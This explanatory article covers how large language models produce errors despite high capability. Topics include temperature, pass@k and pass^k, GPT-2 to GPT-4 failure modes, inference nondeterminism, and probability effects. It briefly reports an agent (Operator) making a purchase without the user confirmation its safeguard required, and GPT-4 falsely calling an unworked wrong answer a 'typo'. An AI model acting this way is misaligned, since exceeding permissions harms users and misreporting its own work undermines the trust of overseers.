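# Reliability and capability in large language models: occasional errors, failed self-correction and compounding mistakes

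## How language models write, and what capability, reliability and robustness mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and then on examples and feedback, until its continuations serve as answers, essays or working code. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. The strongest models now contribute to research mathematics, yet they still make mistakes on questions that most people find trivial. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 such questions to 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam*. In one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and models from several companies get it wrong.

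### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Everything it can see when it chooses the next token is its context: the user's question, any standing instructions, and whatever the model itself has written so far. From the context the network computes one number, a score, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

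probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the calculation on the longer context. Researchers call this autoregressive generation.

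Measurements in *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the effect of temperature. The paper used a question that circulated online in February 2026, which asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The researchers measured how strongly six openly downloadable models favoured "walk" over "drive" at the point where the answer belongs. Qwen3.5-27B had the weakest preference, favouring "walk" by about nine to one, so at temperature 1 a draw between the two words would produce "drive" about one time in ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, to 81 to one, while raising it to 2 takes the square root, three to one. Near zero, the program takes the top-scoring token every time, so the model would consistently give the wrong answer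 here. For the small Qwen3-4B, the odds were around a million to one, too high for any sensible temperature to correct.

The new token becomes part of the input and is not erased, so a model can correct a mistake only by writing more text after it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) starts from the observation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would confidently answer "walk" to the car-wash question and then justify that answer fluently. Once "walk" is in the context, the most likely continuations are reasons for walking, since in most human writing the reasons that follow a stated position support it. The written word may not be the whole cause, though. The study also looks for signs of the commitment in a network's internal activity before any answer appears, and if those signs are real, the word is partly a result of that earlier commitment.

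### Chains of thought, reasoning models and agents

A chain of thought reverses that order. The model writes intermediate steps first, so they are already in the context when it writes the answer. Early users got this by asking for it. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long the chain may get.

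An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act and see the results. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe a typical arrangement in Thinkingbox, their test environment for office work such as refunds and booking changes. At each turn, the model writes either a message to the customer or a tool call. The surrounding software runs the call on a company database and adds the result or error message to the context, and then the model takes another turn. The agent's context therefore accumulates the results of its actions as well as its own text, and the loop can run for a long time.

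### Three failures

Language models can get easy questions wrong, as the car-wash question shows. Li and colleagues cite a test of 53 models from early 2026, in which 42 wrongly recommended walking on a single try and only five gave the right answer on all ten tries. By November, the five best models in a test that Kelly and colleagues deliberately built from questions earlier models had got wrong answered 96 to 98% of the easy questions correctly on a single try.

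Sometimes a model comes close to correcting an error but leaves it in place. *Committed Before Reasoning* describes an openly downloadable model that had settled on walking, got as far as writing "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe...", and still did not change its answer.

A long output can also depart from what the user asked for. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe how a newspaper columnist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. The agent made a $31.43 purchase without the user confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required.

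### Capability, reliability and robustness

Capability is what a model can do in at least some attempts under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does what it is capable of. Robustness is how little its success changes when the wording or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that helps a person who writes "I want to cancel my subscription" but fails one who writes "please end my plan".

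The car wash question shows the difference between capability and robustness. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question under six conditions, 20 times each. The model never answered the bare question correctly, and telling it what role to play made no difference. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised its score to 85%, and adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised it to 95%. The fullest prompt scored 100%. Some of these prompts add facts, so the later gains don't come from wording alone, but the instruction that reached 85% didn't say where the car was. The model already had what it needed to answer, though someone who only repeated the bare question 20 times would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

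Everyday usage is looser. People often call a system "robust" if it keeps working when a request is reworded or simply run again, so the word covers both robustness and reliability. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat robustness as one part of a broad notion of reliability, which they measure with twelve metrics. People also disagree about whether reliability is itself a kind of capability. The narrow definitions at least let researchers measure each property separately.

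### pass@k and pass^k

To measure capability and reliability, researchers run the same task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), an OpenAI paper, introduced the usual way to estimate it. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. They wanted a measure for customer service, where every customer needs a good answer.

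If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

and the score on a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. With a single attempt the two are the same number. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

Two imaginary models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20. Model B solves each task with probability 0.8. On one run, A scores exactly 80% and B scores about 80%, so nobody could tell which model was which from the totals alone.

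| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@2 | 80% | 96% |
| pass^2 | 80% | 64% |
| pass@8 | 80% | 99.9997% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |

Suppose a firm has 100 jobs to do every week. With model A, a few weeks of checking show which 20 jobs it gets wrong, so the firm gives those to people and lets the model do the other 80 unchecked. Model B also gets 20 jobs wrong this week, but on average 16 of those will go right next week and 16 others will go wrong, so someone has to check all 100 every week. Rabanser and colleagues make this point about dividing work between people and agents. *New Paper*, a plain-language companion piece by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, distinguishes accuracy, which is about how often failures happen, from reliability, which is about what kind of failures they are.

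A's advantage depends on the firm being able to recognise the jobs A will fail. That is easy if the same jobs recur. If every job is new, the failures need to share some visible feature, and a description such as "pictures with overlapping objects" would be much more useful than a list of 20 past mistakes. B also has an advantage where a cheap and trustworthy check exists, because the firm can rerun each failed job until it passes. This takes 1.25 attempts per job on average and gets nearly everything done, while rerunning A's failed jobs never gets it past 80.

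### Where real models fall

A and B are the two extremes. For a model with an average success rate of m, pass^k is at most m, because p^k is never larger than p, and at least m^k, the value for a model with the same success rate on every task. Differences between tasks raise pass^k above m^k because raising to a power is a convex operation, so tasks with high p add more to the average than tasks with low p subtract. (For pass@k the limits are m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, and differences between tasks lower it.) Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore warn against computing either measure from a benchmark's overall average. It has to be computed for each task first and then averaged.

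The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is large in practice. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all eight tries. If it had been equally likely to solve each task, it would have solved about 2% on all eight. So it was unreliable, but much of its success came from tasks it solved nearly every time.

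Newer models fall between A and B. In the Thinkingbox tests of Li and colleagues, which gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks on every attempt (its pass^20). The smaller Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so on most tasks it resembled model B, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. Strong models show a similar pattern in financial auditing. The best of the eleven models in *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) passed 69% of single attempts but completed only 20 of the 45 tasks (44%) on all eight tries.

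Two models can also have similar capability but very different reliability. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, ran three models ten times each on a small exam. On its yes-or-no style questions, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k were nearly the same at every k. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, pass@k climbed towards Astra's by k = 5, while pass^k dropped. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found a similar difference between two models from the same company. GPT-6 Astra solved each of 25 solvable engineering problems in all three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 all three times, although the two models' statistical margins overlapped when only the first run was counted.

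Training can change one of the two measures much more than the other. After the makers of Thinkingbox gave Qwen3.8-27B further reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind, its average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the versions before and after this training and found that the gap was not statistically significant at pass@5 and almost vanished at pass@20. They interpret this to mean that the training mostly raised the success rate on tasks the model could already solve sometimes.

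Pass@k can overstate capability because it counts lucky guesses. Choosing between "walk" and "drive" by coin flip gives a pass@8 of 99.6%. The measure is most informative when k is small and a correct answer is hard to reach by chance, as with a working program or a completed audit sheet.

Estimating pass^k is difficult because a test can include only a limited number of runs. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and estimated pass^4 as the share of all possible sets of four runs that contain no failure. If c of n runs succeed, that share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With one failure in six runs, five of the fifteen possible sets contain no failure, so a question with 83% accuracy gets a pass^4 of 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

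Their main measure is even stricter. Each question comes in four versions that differ in surface details but test the same skill, and a model must answer every version correctly on four runs, for 16 correct answers in all. The measure therefore combines reliability and robustness, much as the everyday sense of "reliability" does. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, is right on 97.8% of single attempts and on 92.4% of these sets of 16. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on this measure comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its runs, as model A would, and about half from questions that it got right on only some runs.

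The proportion changes with reasoning effort. On its lowest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 14 reasoning tokens per question and had a pass@4 of 97.9% and a pass^4 of 90.7% on individual questions. On its highest setting, it wrote an average of 204 tokens, and its pass@4 was still 97.9%, but its pass^4 rose to 97.5%. The extra reasoning did not change the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in four tries, but it removed nearly all the variation between runs. The model still got about 2% of the questions wrong practically every time.

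## How the errors changed from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages from February 2019. It was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, so it could continue a document but had not been trained to follow instructions. To get a news story, a user typed the first sentences of one. GPT-3 (2020) worked the same way on a much larger scale. GPT-4 (2023) had a second stage of training, which used people's judgements of its answers to adjust what it wrote. Its mistakes therefore differ from GPT-2's for at least two reasons, size and training, and the evidence does not always show which one caused a particular difference.

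### GPT-2: repetition, lost threads and underwater fires

*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2, showed samples that held together for a page or more. It also reported that the model repeated itself, changed topic abruptly, and sometimes wrote about impossible things such as fires burning under water. A good sample usually took a few tries. On topics that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and on technical or obscure topics it could do badly. At a 50% success rate, three tries give an 87.5% chance of at least one good sample (pass@3) but only a 12.5% chance that all three are good (pass^3). People who saw only hand-picked samples got a much better impression of GPT-2 than people who used it.

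The most famous GPT-2 sample is a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) picked it for *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* from ten continuations of the same short opening. It has a named biologist, quotations and a newspaper tone. But the animals are named after their "distinctive horn" in one sentence and have four horns in the next.

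The unselected samples are worse. One continues a history of American Civil War soldiers by describing a captain who was born in Virginia "in 1829 during the Revolution" and was later promoted to second lieutenant, a lower rank. Any one of these sentences could pass in a regimental history, and a reader has to check them against each other or against known dates to see that the account is nonsense.

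The same paper shows the smallest GPT-2 model changing topic in the middle of a page. While continuing the same Civil War passage, the model produced the marker that separates one document from the next, then started a news report about Syria. An unrelated document often follows that marker in the training text, so the switch was a reasonable prediction, even though it was useless to a reader.

GPT-2 could also answer factual questions if the context began with some example questions and answers. It gave exactly the right answer to 4.1% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, while systems that looked up documents got 30 to 50%. Alec Radford, the paper's first author, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 17 right.

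GPT-2's own probabilities partly predicted these errors. On the 1% of questions where it assigned its answer the highest probability, it was right 63.1% of the time. Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2 well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right, and listed its 30 most confident answers. Those answers had an average probability of 59%, and 22 of them (73%) were right, a difference that chance could easily produce in so short a list. The eight errors include California as the largest US state by land area, Montana as the state on Montana's western border, and Janet Yellen, who had chaired the Federal Reserve, as the person who appoints its chair. These wrong answers were still of the right kind, a state or a person.

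### Why GPT-2 got stuck in loops

Sometimes GPT-2 repeated the same phrase until it reached its length limit. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the unicorn opening to a large version of GPT-2 and used beam search, which looks for the continuation that is most probable as a whole. The output repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over.

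They measured the problem by letting the model continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a loop when a phrase repeated at least three times at the end of the passage. The rows below differ only in the rule for choosing the next token, except for the last row, which describes text written by people.

| Rule for choosing the next token | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
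|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token (greedy) | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Draw from the 40 most probable, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Draw from the 40 most probable | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Draw from the whole vocabulary | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A value of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Human writing scores 12.38 and greedy output scores 1.50, so people do not write the most predictable next word for long. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

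Loops reinforce themselves because each time a phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones. Under the greedy rule, the model can't leave the loop once repeating the phrase is the most probable continuation at every token. A random draw gives it a chance to leave at each token, and that chance is greater early on, before the probability of repeating has risen very high.

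Drawing each token from the whole vocabulary causes a different problem. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are wrong at any given point. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but if their combined probability is 1%, a 200-token passage will contain two of them on average, and each stays in the context and influences what follows. Using this method to continue a story about stranded whales, GPT-2 wrote about a migration of "umidauda", an animal that does not exist.

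Nucleus sampling, which the same paper introduced, removes this tail. The program sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from the set. With p = 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.96 is the only candidate, but when hundreds of next words are plausible, hundreds can remain. A fixed limit of 40 candidates would keep too many tokens in the first case and too few in the second.

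Nucleus sampling brought both the frequency of loops and the perplexity close to the human figures without any change to the model, but the text could still be false or inconsistent. The nucleus version of the whale story, for example, begins to mix up whales and birds. Strict loops were also only part of the repetition problem. Radford and colleagues had generated their unicorn sample and many others by sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, which rarely causes such loops, yet OpenAI still listed repetitive text among GPT-2's faults.

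In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between loops in a model's output and repetition in its training data. When they made the model ignore some of the repeated words during training, loops became much rarer. They argue that several earlier remedies worked for the same reason, by penalising repetition in the data. On this account, the tendency to repeat comes from the training data, and the sampling rule determines whether a loop takes hold.

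### GPT-3: fluent pages and failed sums

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers found its writing much better but said it still sometimes repeated ideas within a document. Over long enough passages, it lost coherence, contradicted itself and included sentences or whole paragraphs that did not follow from the text before them. They also noticed informally that it struggled with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

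"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether readers could distinguish GPT-3's news articles from real ones. GPT-3 received the titles and subtitles of 25 real news stories, along with three other articles as a guide to the format, and wrote its own versions, which averaged 200 words. About 80 Americans judged a mixture of these and real articles. They identified the machine-written articles correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. A separate group was correct 86% of the time on articles from a deliberately bad model. With articles of about 500 words, the results were almost the same, at 52% and 88%.

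Readers most easily identified as machine-written an article that quotes a television host saying "You can change your mind" three times in a row, much like a GPT-2 loop. They identified it 61% of the time. They had the most trouble with a report on a split in the United Methodist Church, which they identified only 12% of the time. According to that article, the church had split once before, in 1968, when about a tenth of its members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The 1968 event was actually a merger, in which the Methodist Church and the Evangelical United Brethren formed the United Methodist Church. The article has the right year and churches but reverses what happened, and nothing in the prose suggests a mistake.

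The test provides little evidence about long documents, because 500 words may be too few for GPT-3 to become incoherent. But in page-length texts, bad writing was no longer a reliable sign of factual errors.

GPT-3 was tested on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type, with worked examples in the context. It got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. On addition and subtraction, it scored 25 to 26% with four-digit numbers and 9 to 10% with five-digit numbers.

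A fixed chance of error at each digit would not produce this pattern. A score of 80.2% on three digits corresponds to about 93% per digit, and at that rate the model would still get about 69% of five-digit sums right. Whatever method GPT-3 used became less accurate per digit as the numbers grew. It was not simply recalling answers, since only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in its training data. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake also made by children who know the procedure but execute it badly.

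As with the car-wash question, GPT-3's score depended on how the researchers asked. It answered 4.0% of four-digit addition problems correctly with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several.

### GPT-4: exam passes and elementary slips

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 put the model around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had been around the bottom 10%. The results were uneven, however. On the AMC 10, a multiple-choice mathematics contest for school pupils, GPT-4 scored 30 points out of 150. The contest has 25 questions with five options each and awards six points for a right answer, so random guessing would also earn 30 on average.

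OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence in other areas. It could be confidently wrong, and it did not double-check its work when a mistake was likely.

The report also compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that uses human feedback. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after. The raw model was therefore very well calibrated, as GPT-2 had been with far less knowledge, but the training that turned GPT-4 into a helpful assistant worsened its calibration. This affected ordinary users indirectly, because a chat window shows a fluent sentence but not the probability behind it.

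Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, also from 2023. They asked it for sums of two products, such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. With single-digit numbers, it got only 58 out of 100 right. When they told it to write the intermediate steps before the answer, it got every sum right, even with numbers up to 40.

In one exchange, GPT-4 gave a wrong total for a sum of this kind, then worked through the steps and reached the correct one. When the researchers pointed out the discrepancy, it said the first number had been a typo. GPT-4 had produced that number without any written working, and nothing in the way a language model writes corresponds to a slip of the finger. A person who noticed two conflicting numbers might plausibly call the first a typo, so the explanation was a likely continuation whether or not it was true.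 GPT-4 could still find the right answer once it had written out the steps, and later studies tested how often models do this without help.

GPT-3's failures at long addition and GPT-4's at short sums have different explanations. Examples in the context raised GPT-3's score on four-digit addition to only about a quarter. One extra instruction raised GPT-4's score on single-digit problems from 58% to 100%, so GPT-4 was able to solve them but often didn't when asked directly.

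Repetition returned in a new form when researchers ran GPT-4 as an agent. Kwa, West and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In 12 of them, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, such as running a command that returned the same error each time. In another eight, it gave up early and submitted a nonsensical answer or one it had not checked. A later version, GPT-4 Turbo, misplaced a backslash in a short program and failed to fix it despite many attempts.

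Only two of 32 failed runs by o1, a reasoning model from 2024, involved repeated actions. Half of its failures came from giving up early, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. Kwa and colleagues caution that the two sets of failures are not directly comparable, because o1 solved more of the easy tasks and so failed at harder ones. Still, the fall in runs with repeated actions, from 12 for GPT-4 to two for o1, is large and fits their observation that models from GPT-4o onwards recovered better from mistakes.

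### Two seconds, nine seconds, four minutes

METR, a research organisation, later put all three models on a single scale, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues give GPT-2 a horizon of two seconds. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, lists 8.9 seconds for GPT-3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's public data and puts GPT-4 at four minutes. The scale has since reached its upper limit, and a May 2026 note in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

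The two shortest horizons, those of GPT-2 and GPT-3, are based on 66 one-step tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four. Guessing gets a quarter of such questions right, which affects both horizons. GPT-2's context of 1,024 tokens was too short for the agent software, so METR could not run it on longer tasks and scored it zero on them. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so METR used davinci-002, which OpenAI describes as equivalent. Davinci-002 attempted the longer tasks and failed all of them.

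GPT-4's four-minute horizon is uncertain for another reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time they take people rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so in that range a small improvement in a model can raise its horizon by many minutes. Slightly different tasks could have made GPT-4's figure noticeably higher or lower, but the rise from seconds to minutes is too large for this to explain.

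A model still fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues report that the horizon at an 80% success rate is generally four to six times shorter. If that ratio holds for GPT-4, its 80% horizon would be only about 40 to 60 seconds.

### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared these generations directly. They tested 32 models from three families: ten OpenAI models from early GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an openly available series. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, each at many levels of difficulty and in 15 wordings. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, evasions and text that did not address the question.

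Zhou and colleagues first asked whether models fail on the questions that people find hard, a property they called difficulty concordance. Accuracy broadly fell as human ratings of difficulty rose. But the newer models had made most of their gains on the harder questions and still made mistakes on easy ones. Even for models that did well on much harder problems, the study found no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking the answers.

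Avoidance, where a model gives no usable answer, changed the most. Early GPT-3 models did this often. Larger models trained with human feedback did it much less, but many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. For several of these models, more than 60% of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers rather than avoidance. The newer models also did not avoid questions more often as the questions got harder, as a careful person would.

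Both size and training help to explain this. A small model without instruction training often wanders off or echoes the question, which counts as avoidance even though the model has not assessed whether it can answer. A larger model has learned enough about the form of answers to produce a suitable kind of answer, such as a town for a geography question, even when it cannot identify the right one. Human-feedback training then makes it more likely to answer the user's question. If raters prefer a plausible reply to an admission of ignorance, and do not check every fact, the training rewards confident guessing. Much of GPT-3's apparent caution was simply failure to answer, so the lower rate of avoidance in larger models does not mean that GPT-4 lost a caution that GPT-3 had.

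The newer models generally depended less on the exact wording of a question, a kind of robustness the study calls prompt stability. The improvement was uneven, and a wording that worked well for hard questions could do worse on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues also asked people to check the models' answers. Depending on the subject and difficulty, participants accepted roughly 10 to 40% of the wrong answers as correct.

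These results are for models from 2023 or earlier. The test by Kelly and colleagues showed that the leading models now get nearly all easy questions right, so users see such mistakes much less often.

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, verbatim loops and sudden jumps to another document almost disappeared from ordinary answers, although agents could still repeat a failed action. Arithmetic mistakes and false statements became rarer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on its own deliberately difficult tests of factual accuracy. The remaining false statements were harder to spot because they were just as well written as the true ones. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 documentation that such errors can become more dangerous as a model improves, because people who find it accurate on familiar subjects start to trust it on unfamiliar ones.

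## Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A language model can get a question wrong that it answered correctly a minute earlier. It can also solve one version of a puzzle nearly every time and almost never solve another version that is no harder. Four causes account for much of this. The program draws tokens at random, and the arithmetic that produces the token scores can vary slightly between runs even without a random draw. Models are also affected by wording and incidental details that should not matter, and they do better when a task or its answer was common in their training data.

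Asking a model the same question again reveals the effects of random sampling and variations in its arithmetic, but may miss the effects of wording or training data, which can lead it to the same wrong answer every time.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The random choice of a token matters only at certain points in an answer. If a model writes "therefore" where it might have written "so", the rest of the answer is usually unaffected. If it assigns a 5% probability to a wrong digit in the middle of a sum, about one run in 20 will contain that digit, and everything after it builds on the mistake. In a chain of thought, the choice that determines whether the answer is right may come much earlier, when the model settles on a method. The user sees only the finished text and can't tell whether the answer depended on a choice that could easily have gone differently.

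Even at temperature zero, when the model picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, commercial services often return different text for identical requests. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A network performs a huge number of additions for every token, and their order can depend on how many users' requests the computer is processing together. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores when the service is busy. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this difference can swap them, and the two texts diverge from there.

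In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. After He rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical, although the model ran more slowly. Both birthplaces are correct, but the same mechanism can change a right answer to a wrong one when the two are almost equally probable.

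Agents' results also vary for other reasons. Websites change between runs. In τ-bench, the customer-service test, another language model plays the customer and may phrase the same request differently each time.

### The same puzzle with different numbers

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. They used four versions of the puzzle that differed only in the numbers of brothers and sisters, none above seven.

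The researchers ran each version of the puzzle 60 times on GPT-4 with each of three prompts. One prompt encouraged careful thinking, and another allowed only the final number. With every prompt, GPT-4 almost never solved one of the versions and almost always solved another. Its average was 48%, far from its score on either of those versions. Someone who had tried only one of the two would have concluded that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles or that it couldn't, depending on the version. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, with similar swings between versions. Most of the other models stayed below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

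The models could handle parts of the puzzle separately. Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family but changed the question, asking how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. Models that had failed the original almost every time did well on all three, and the swings mostly disappeared. This rules out trouble with reading the numbers, adding them or counting Alice as a girl. The original also requires looking at the family from the brother's side. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models did not recognise the four versions as one problem.

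The puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved all four versions nearly every time, and it could also solve the puzzle when Bob replaced Alice. But its score dropped sharply on a closely related puzzle that featured both children and was not yet public when the model was released. The researchers suspected that the original puzzle was in the training data. To see whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original but stayed poor on the puzzle with both children. Leaked examples could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment can't establish that they did.

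Reasoning models did better, but many still had large swings in accuracy. On a variant about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and OpenAI's o1-mini 53%. The largest conventional models averaged well below 20% across this variant and two harder ones. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 73% on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, but 0.3% on the friends puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% with small swings, although the researchers could not rule out leaked examples for these two models either.

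The study covers a handful of puzzles with four to six versions each, so it can't establish how often such gaps occur in ordinary use. It does show that an average can obscure a large gap between versions, and that running one version many times will not reveal that gap.

### Common answers and rare ones

Knowing how a model was trained makes some of its failures easier to predict. Models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted that the likelihood of a piece of text would therefore affect accuracy even on tasks with a fixed rule and one right answer, where it should be irrelevant. They tested five models, including GPT-4, on 11 tasks.

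One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or an improbable string of words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Other tasks gave differences in the same direction:

| Task for GPT-4 | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
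|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher (probability of the answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words (probability of the answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher (probability of the input) | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (frequency of the variant) | 42% | 23% |

How common a task is also affects accuracy. Shifting letters by 13 places, a well-known internet joke cipher, is over 100 times more common online than shifting by 12, and GPT-4 did much better at it. GPT-4 could also multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly with a similar formula that has no everyday use. It was better at counting 30 things than 29, a number that people write less often.

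A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the coded message favours the right word by 20 to one, and ordinary English favours a different word by 50 to one. If the network combines the two kinds of evidence by multiplying the odds, the result is 50 to 20 in favour of the wrong word, and the model writes the right one only 29% of the time. If English instead favours the right word by 50 to one, the combined odds are 1,000 to one and the model almost never fails. A program that followed the rule exactly would ignore how likely the word is in ordinary English, but a trained network has learned to use both kinds of evidence because favouring probable text improved its predictions almost everywhere in its training data.

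The resulting errors are hard for a reader to catch. For example, a wrongly decoded message that is closer to ordinary English than the true message looks more correct.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for models, not impossible. They mostly used plain requests, and they note that asking for intermediate steps can raise accuracy a lot. They also did not consider the training on instructions and feedback that follows pretraining. A follow-up by the same group on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, found much higher accuracy, especially on rare variants of common tasks. But o1 still did better on probable cases and needed fewer reasoning tokens for them. Probability may also explain some of GPT-4's uneven results on the sibling puzzle, since changing the numbers changes the right answer, but four versions are too few to test this.

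### Errors that remain when the test is correct

Some apparent model errors are errors in the test. If a benchmark's answer key contains a few wrong or ambiguous answers, a score of 96% can't show whether the model is failing 4% of the time or hardly at all. Developers tend to treat such a benchmark as solved and move on to harder ones.

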